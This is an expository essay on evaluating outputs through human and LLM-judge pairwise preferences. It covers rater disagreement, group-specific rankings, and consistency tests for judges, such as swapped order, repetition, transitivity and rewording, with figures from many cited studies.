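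Asking the same people to judge a pair twice can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. A rater who picks A with probability *p* has a *p*² + (1 − *p*)² chance of repeating a verdict. In the divided population, where one group picks A 90% of the time and the other 10%, this chance is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, for both groups. In the indifferent population, it is 50%. If 20 people from the divided population judge the pair twice, there is an 86% chance that at least 15 will repeat their verdict, which is enough to reject coin flipping at the 5% level. Two different people agree half the time in both populations. In general, the rate at which raters agree with themselves exceeds the rate at which they agree with each other by twice the variance of *p* across raters.

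This assumes that people judge afresh the second time. Someone who remembers the first verdict may repeat it to seem consistent, and someone who always clicks the left-hand summary will look reliable unless the researcher swaps the order. A repeated verdict also doesn't prove good judgment, since a rater who missed the contradiction in the flea-treatment summary may well miss it again.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI replies and judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same reply 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". They could also answer "about the same", so two random verdicts would favour the same reply less than half the time. The slight preferences were probably not pure guesses, but they were much less stable than those in the 90/10 example. The researchers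 tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, which gives cleaner labels but leaves out the close comparisons.

Repeated verdicts are useful only if the dataset records who gave them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that without annotators' identities, infinitely many populations could have produced the same vote shares, even with data on every pair.

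### Disagreement among experts

In several studies from 2026, experts agreed poorly with one another. This suggests that disagreement isn't mostly error, because if it were, experts should agree better than other people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to mental-health prompts from 1 to 5 on eight factors, after a 90-minute training session. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists' ratings differed more on replies about suicide than on replies about ADHD.

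The lowest value was for "boundaries", which concerns how clearly a reply states the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2, explaining in an interview that a high mark required the reply to say outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another, who thought it was enough for the reply to recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy, gave an average of 3.8. Their combined average of about 3 matches neither view.

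Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203. Alpha can turn negative simply because one rater is much stricter than another. Jafari and colleagues instead conclude that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low, but someone who gives almost every reply a 2 can't be doing that. The study clearly shows that the psychiatrists used different standards, but not that they would disagree about which of two replies is better. On boundaries, about 85% of pairs would be tied under the strict psychiatrist's ratings.

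More direct evidence comes from *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), where experts choosing between therapy-style replies agreed about as often as they would by chance. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a fixed panel of experts was unanimous on only about half of the conversational replies it rated. *GrowLoop* traces the disagreements to style, different readings of the user's feelings, and whether a reply should offer advice. A short reply can seem cold to someone who values emotional support but suitably restrained to someone who values privacy.

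Experts can agree well even on creative work. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), each pair of the three expert annotators agreed on 76.8% to 84.8% of 500 story comparisons. Each comparison was between a story from a specially trained model and one from a baseline, so many of the stories compared may have differed clearly in quality.

Disagreement between groups also depends on the outputs. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, trained writers and general readers disagreed about AI passages from prompted models, which the trained writers preferred 17.3% of the time. When the researchers instead trained a model on each author's complete works, the trained writers preferred the AI passages 62% of the time, and both groups favoured the AI.

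### What a single ranking means

When groups of raters prefer different outputs, a single ranking depends on who votes. Suppose 60% of voters belong to a group that picks output A over output B 90% of the time, and the other 40% belong to a group that picks A 10% of the time. A wins 58% of the votes and leads by 56 Elo points. If the groups' shares change to 45% and 55%, A wins only 46% of the votes and B leads by 28 points, even though each group's preferences are the same as before.

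One alternative is to publish a ranking for each group. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this for 28 chatbots, using comparisons by 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Their model, a version of Davidson's tie model, gives each chatbot an overall score plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. It estimates these together, so the estimates for small groups also draw on the rest of the data.

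A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. Between the same age groups in the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Some of these differences must be noise, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots had almost the same score. Participants also chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have asked about different things rather than preferred different answers to the same question.

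Group rankings also hide disagreement within groups. Halpern and colleagues observe that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups may have too little data. They propose reporting a weighted set of reward functions instead, each ranking the outputs differently. If 60% of people prefer output A to output B, functions with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. They prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed average squared error in the vote shares.

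In their tests, these sets matched vote shares better than the best possible single ranking, which has to predict 0% or 100% for every pair. A single ranking is a weak baseline, because a Bradley-Terry model can also predict intermediate shares such as 60%. The method also can't tell apart the two populations in the 50/50 example, since half the weight would favour A in both.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with a probability of using each model, chosen so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. In the 60/40 example, A wins only 10% of the smaller group's comparisons with B. Using A and B equally often, instead of always using A, raises that group's worst-case win rate from 10% to 30% but lowers the larger group's from 50% to 30%.

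On Arena votes grouped by prompt language, the ordinary version of this method put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the version that protects the worst-off group spread its probability over four models. For the five most divided pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. These pairs were picked from many because they were the most divided, so chance may have inflated the figures.

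A developer can also fit a model to each person. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to predict nine experts' scores for business proposals. Without fine-tuning, a language model matched an expert's score exactly 16% of the time on average, and fine-tuning on a few of each expert's own scores raised this to 33%. In a separate test of a method that edits the model directly, adding the expert's written criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. People's descriptions of their standards may therefore be a poor substitute for examples of their judgments.

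Personal models need data from every user, and Halpern and colleagues warn that they can create echo chambers. People's inconsistency also limits the models' accuracy. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The sample could have been as small as eight scores, but if the percentages are typical, a model that matches an expert's scores 33% of the time does almost as well as the experts do at matching their own.

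## Tests of a judge's consistency

A tester can find some of a judge's errors without knowing which output is better, by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the outputs or the day of the judgment, and checking whether the verdict changes. This is especially useful for outputs close in quality, because nobody has reliable answers to check the verdicts against.

A preference model that scores each output separately will automatically pass most of the five tests below. It gives identical texts the same score, the order of the outputs can't affect their scores, repeated runs give the same score, and a ranking by numeric score can't contain a cycle. Only the rewording test is of much use for such a model.

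### Identical pairs

The simplest test is to give a judge two copies of the same output and ask which is better. The judge should always report no preference, so the main statistic is how often it does.

For decades, food researchers have asked people to choose between identical samples. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave over 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were as close to identical as possible. When people compared potato crisps and had one "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it. With two or three such options, up to 60% chose one of them. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, found that Americans chose "no preference" between identical grapefruit juices 24% of the time, and Japanese people only 9%.

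People seem to state preferences between identical samples largely because the question implies that they should have one. Some researchers keep only the consumers who report no preference in such a test, typically 20% to 35%. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* describes unusual instructions that reversed this pressure, after which 80% to 90% remained. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found slightly fewer false preferences when people used rating scales instead. The best scale did well only because it had fewer categories, which makes equal ratings more likely.

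Besides screening people out, researchers can use responses to identical samples as a baseline, as Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) explain in *Paired Preference Tests*. Suppose 30% of readers report no preference between identical summaries and the rest split evenly. If two different summaries get the same result, it gives no sign that anyone prefers either. But if only 10% report no preference and 45% choose each summary, readers are probably divided. The baseline can therefore help distinguish divided readers from indifferent ones without asking anyone twice.

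The baseline has to come from a large sample, though. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) showed that an earlier test gave too many false positives when the baseline sample wasn't large. If the baseline comes from as many people as the comparison itself, a test that treats the baseline as exact will find a false difference in the rate of "no preference" about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

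Readers can see when two texts are identical, so a tester has to hide the repetition, for example by having them score the same summary at two different times. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human assessors scored identical summaries inconsistently.

When a language-model judge must choose between two identical texts, its verdict can reflect only position or chance, because swapping the texts leaves the prompt unchanged. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, ran a similar test with 100 different paragraphs of made-up words, none meaningfully better than another. Six language models had to pick a winner from each pair, and Li estimated how often each model departed from its own overall ranking. The estimates for these paragraphs and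 for paragraphs of random English words ranged from 20% to 50%, where 50% means no ranking at all. Li considers estimates near 50% good here, because a lower one means that the model ranked nonsense fairly consistently.

### Swapped order

The judge compares outputs A and B twice, with their order swapped the second time. If it picks the same position both times, it has reversed its verdict. When one output is better, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that reverses on 50% of such pairs can be right at most 75% of the time.

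Reversals can come from position bias or from chance. Let *a* be the probability that the judge picks A when A comes first, and *b* the probability when A comes second. Then

P(first position both times) = *a*(1 − *b*)

P(second position both times) = (1 − *a*)*b*

The sum, *a* + *b*, is the reversal rate, and the difference, *a* − *b*, is how much coming first raises an output's chance of winning. If order has no effect, the output has the same chance *p* of winning in either position, and the reversal rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured a reversal rate of 55.4% across judges from four families of open-weight models. Random verdicts can't explain a rate that high, so position must have affected the verdicts.

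Zarei and colleagues had four language models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all to about the same length, and had four judges compare the summaries in both orders. They also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries.

| Judge | Layout | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52.3% | 1.0% |
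| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The direction of a judge's position bias can therefore change with the layout of the prompt. The direction also differs between other studies of GPT-4o-mini. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), it mostly chose the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it picked the second position both times on 273 pairs and the first both times on 27. The same counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 794 and 1.

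Newer and larger models tend to have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no position bias in models that reason at length, but it tested them on multiple-choice questions and sets of documents, not on judging.

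A judge with no overall position bias may still often reverse its verdict when the two outputs are swapped. With the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b favoured neither position, yet it reversed on 24% of pairs. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, favoured the first position only moderately but kept their verdicts after a swap 64.8% of the time. A tester should report the reversal rate as well as the average bias.

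Reversals become more common as the quality gap shrinks, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links position bias, changes between runs, cycles and disagreement with people to the size of that gap. The bias itself doesn't have to grow. Suppose coming first always adds 1 to an output's log-odds and coming second subtracts 1:

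| A's lead in log-odds | A wins when first | A wins when second | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 29% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 5% |

Similarity of wording is a poor guide to which pairs will reverse. In Zarei and colleagues' data, the average cosine similarity was 0.876 for pairs that reversed and 0.868 for pairs that didn't.

### What to do with a reversal

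When a judge's verdict reverses after the outputs swap places, an analyst can average the two verdicts or call the pair a tie. If the judge only names a winner, the two methods usually give the same result, because averaging gives each output half a win. They differ when the judge's probabilities are available. Suppose the judge gives output A a 90% chance of winning when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The reversal would make the pair a tie, but the average is 65% in favour of A. Averaging is better for ranking because it keeps this information. Calling a tie is more cautious and may be better if the verdict will train a preference model, but a tie shows only that the judge couldn't separate the outputs reliably.

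*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a third option, picking the winner of a reversed pair at random. This is fair on average but adds noise. If 100 of 300 pairs reverse, the random picks alone give the win rate a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't reliably make its verdicts more consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to a question about overall quality, verdicts differed between the two orders more often in six of eight settings. These differences include pairs that the judge called equal in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rate rose from 53% to 70%.

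The researchers got better results by having judges compare the summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Adding both the Equal option and a written analysis before each choice reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%. But the judges then called 51% to 67% of the comparisons equal in both orders, and named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. With the summaries first, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice in 37% of the comparisons where it named a winner in both orders, slightly more than without the Equal option. A judge that always answers "Equal" never reverses, so a low disagreement rate means little unless the tester also reports how often the judge picks the same winner in both orders.

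Most of the remaining disagreement was about informativeness, with a median of 43%, compared with 4% for fluency. The judges were mostly consistent in saying that both summaries read well, but had trouble deciding which facts mattered more.

### Repetition

The tester can also repeat a comparison without changing anything. The statistic is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

The repeated comparisons of AI replies showed that people's slight preferences are less stable than their strong ones. *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2015) compared several ways of testing preferences for drinks and crisps. Even people who were consistent within one kind of test were inconsistent across kinds, so repeating the same question may make a preference look more stable than it is.

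Language models change their verdicts too, even at temperature zero, though the changes mostly cancelled out in the overall score when Yorke reran Arena-Hard. Li had ChatGPT (GPT-4.1 mini) compare all 4,950 pairs of 100 short poems in both orders, three times. The share of pairs whose verdict reversed with the order was very stable, at 39.01%, 38.95% and 39.03%, but these figures don't show whether the same pairs reversed each time.

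If a judge's verdict changes when the same comparison is repeated, its verdicts are at least partly random, and more votes will help. If a judge picks A 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent verdicts will favour A 73% of the time. But extra votes with the outputs shown in the same order won't remove a position bias.

A judge whose output never varies passes the repetition test whatever its faults, but the test still provides a baseline for the swapped-order test. If 22% of verdicts change after a swap, order has little effect when 20% change on repetition alone, but it causes most of the reversals when only 2% do.

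### Separating position bias from other errors

In October 2025, Li proposed estimating both kinds of error from a judge's verdicts alone. In the simpler version, every verdict has the same chance ε of being wrong, whichever text comes first. A reversal happens when exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε).

Each text gains a point for every opponent it beats in both orders, loses a point for every opponent that beats it in both orders, and gets nothing for a reversal. With *N* texts and no errors, the scores would be *N* − 1, *N* − 3, ..., −(*N* − 1). Errors bring the scores closer together. Li simulates scores for many values of ε and chooses the value that best reproduces how far the real scores depart from the error-free sequence.

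The second version has two error rates, ε₊ for when the better text comes first and ε₋ for when it comes second. Li estimates these from repeated comparisons in each order. For ChatGPT on the poems, the single error rate was 13.0%, while ε₊ was 15.5% and ε₋ was 10.0%. The two rates were similar for most of the models, at least on slogans, poems and academic abstracts.

The estimate for poems doesn't fit the data well. An error rate of 13% implies reversals on 23% of pairs, but ChatGPT reversed on 39%, which would require an error rate of about 27%. The top poem's score of 98 also means it beat 98 of the 99 others in both orders, which would be practically impossible if every comparison had a 13% chance of error. The errors were probably concentrated on close pairs, so no single rate fits both close and clear pairs.

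A simpler calculation separates the two rates without repeated comparisons, by recording which position wins when the judge reverses:

P(first position both times) = (1 − ε₊)ε₋

P(second position both times) = ε₊(1 − ε₋)

For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, Zarei and colleagues' figures imply error rates of 2% when the better summary comes first and 53% when it comes second. For GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first, the rates are 14% and 13%, so almost all of its errors look random. These rates are rough because the calculation also assumes the same error rates for every pair. In both methods, the "better" summary is the one ranked higher in the judge's own underlying ranking, which may be wrong.

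### Transitivity

A judge's verdicts form a cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The usual statistic is the share of trios of outputs that form a cycle. Flipping a coin for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles.

When a judge's verdicts on the same pair vary, transitivity has to be defined in terms of probabilities. *Weak stochastic transitivity* means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also requires A's win rate over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, a 57% win rate for A over C satisfies the weak version but not the strong one. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because the first two win rates determine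 the third, which in this example would be about 65%.

A single cycle doesn't violate any of these conditions. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and the judge gives one verdict per pair:

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Trios that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 55% | 65% | 23% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 2% |

Close outputs will produce many cycles by chance, so the tester needs many verdicts on each pair to test stochastic transitivity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle, so a clear excess in one direction is evidence against the model.

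In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. They chose four trios of models with different gaps in performance and averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair of responses.

| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third model | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
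|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to the coin-flip rate throughout, and its verdict on at least one pair changed with position for over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 32 instructions for the well-separated trio and 68 for the close one. Each row covers a single trio, but the same pattern appeared across all trios of the 20 models in the study.

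Position bias explains some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. They were more common when swapping the order of at least one pair in the trio reversed the verdict, though they also occurred when no verdict reversed. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict reduced its position bias but increased its cycles.

These judges are old. In Zarei and colleagues' 2026 study, at most 1.7% of the trios counted formed cycles, and four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had none. But the researchers counted only trios in which each pair had the same winner in both orders, which was between 117 and 365 of 800. This filter probably removed most of the close comparisons, so the result shows that the judges' stable preferences were coherent but doesn't show that the judges can rank close summaries.

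Some published rates look far higher because they measure something else. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max. They treat each reversal as a tie and count every reply in a group linked in a circle by preferences and ties. If A beats B but both tie with C, all three replies count. Ties between close outputs often aren't transitive, so replies can count without any cycle of strict preferences.

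### Cycles from real trade-offs

A cycle isn't always a mistake. Suppose a judge compares three summaries on coverage, accuracy and concision, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three:

| Summary | Coverage | Accuracy | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A judge can apply the same sensible rule every time and still produce a cycle. Suppose it prefers whichever output is better on at least two of three qualities. If output A beats B on coverage and accuracy, B beats C on coverage and concision, and C beats A on accuracy and concision, the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scoring each output with fixed weights for the three qualities would prevent this, but the judge may have no good reason to choose particular weights.

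A group's majority votes can form a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. In the same table, if one reader ranks only by coverage, another only by accuracy and a third only by concision, their majority votes form the same cycle.

When cycles persist over many verdicts and in both presentation orders, a single score per output will hide them. An analyst might then report each quality separately or include the pairwise win rates alongside the ranking.

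### Tournaments

AlpacaEval normally compares every model with one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues tried each of their 20 models as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. Non-transitive preferences can cause such changes, but so can chance, because a win rate from 805 instructions has a margin of error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

Their remedy is a *round-robin tournament*, which compares every pair of models, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. With a correction for length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. Of the 190 pairs of models, the number ordered differently from the human ranking fell from 17 to 13. This small improvement requires about ten times as many comparisons as using one baseline.

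A version that needs fewer matches resembles a Swiss tournament. The current Bradley-Terry scores determine a new model's first opponent, and each result determines the next, much as in a binary search. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes five matches instead of 19, and Xu and colleagues found nearly the same agreement with human votes. Adaptive pairing exaggerated differences between school essays because early wins were often lucky. This should matter less here because each match covers hundreds of instructions.

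### Rewording

The last test changes the wording of both outputs, and sometimes the prompt, in ways that shouldn't affect which output is better. It measures how many rankings change or, if the pairs have labelled winners, how far accuracy falls. The outputs' scores may change, since adding stray quotation marks could reasonably lower both, but their order should stay the same.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary variation, including paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

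All ten models tested lost accuracy on the transformed pairs. Seven of them output scores and three give their judgments in text. Some fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The scoring model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

The benchmark's mathematics pairs were flawed because the correct solution always put the final answer in a box and the incorrect one always put it under a heading. When one transformation swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so the model had relied partly on the format.

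Wu and colleagues then trained a preference model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a reply *y* with human rating *s* and a paraphrase *y*′, the loss is

*L* = (*r*(*y*) − *s*)² + α(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))²

The first term teaches the model to predict the rating, and the second penalizes different scores for the two wordings. With α = 10, accuracy changed as follows from ordinary training to the new training:

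| RewardBench subset | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Paraphrased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 88.6% → 89.1% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 64.0% → 60.0% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 72.8% → 75.0% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 81.7% → 79.4% |

The last column is approximate because it is the accuracy on the original pairs minus the reported drop for paraphrases. The new training lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. It improved accuracy across all transformations on three of the four subsets, including on many kinds of change that weren't in the training data.

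The Chat Hard result matters most for close outputs because its pairs differ in subtle ways. The drop caused by paraphrasing hardly changed there, from 6.6 points to 6.4, and accuracy on the paraphrased pairs fell by about four points. This may be because the penalty, which would be zero for a model that gave every reply the same score, discourages the model from responding to small differences in wording, including some that matter.

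The new model seemed more useful for choosing among drafts. When each model picked the best of 64 drafts, the new model's choices won up to 59% of comparisons against the ordinary model's. Llama 3 70B judged these comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so human verdicts would be stronger evidence.

### A judge can be consistent and wrong

A judge that always picks the longer output would do better on all five tests than a careful reader who sometimes hesitates between two good summaries. It calls identical texts a tie, gives the same verdict in both orders and on every repetition, and never produces a cycle, since lengths can't form one. It also passes the rewording test whenever the longer output stays longer.

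Making a judge more consistent may do little for its accuracy. Yu and colleagues removed the verdicts that caused cycles, about a fifth of the total, from a judge's training data. Their measure of non-transitivity fell from 64% to 51%, but the judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that consistency is an unreliable guide to how well a judge recovers a human ranking, because most inconsistent verdicts concern pairs that hardly affect that ranking. This is reassuring for someone ranking systems of clearly different quality, but less so for someone choosing between two close outputs.

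Some biases don't show up in any of these tests. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from all four model families favoured outputs from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A judge can favour its own family in both orders, on every repetition and without producing any cycles. The researchers detected this bias only by comparing how judges from different families treated the same family's outputs.
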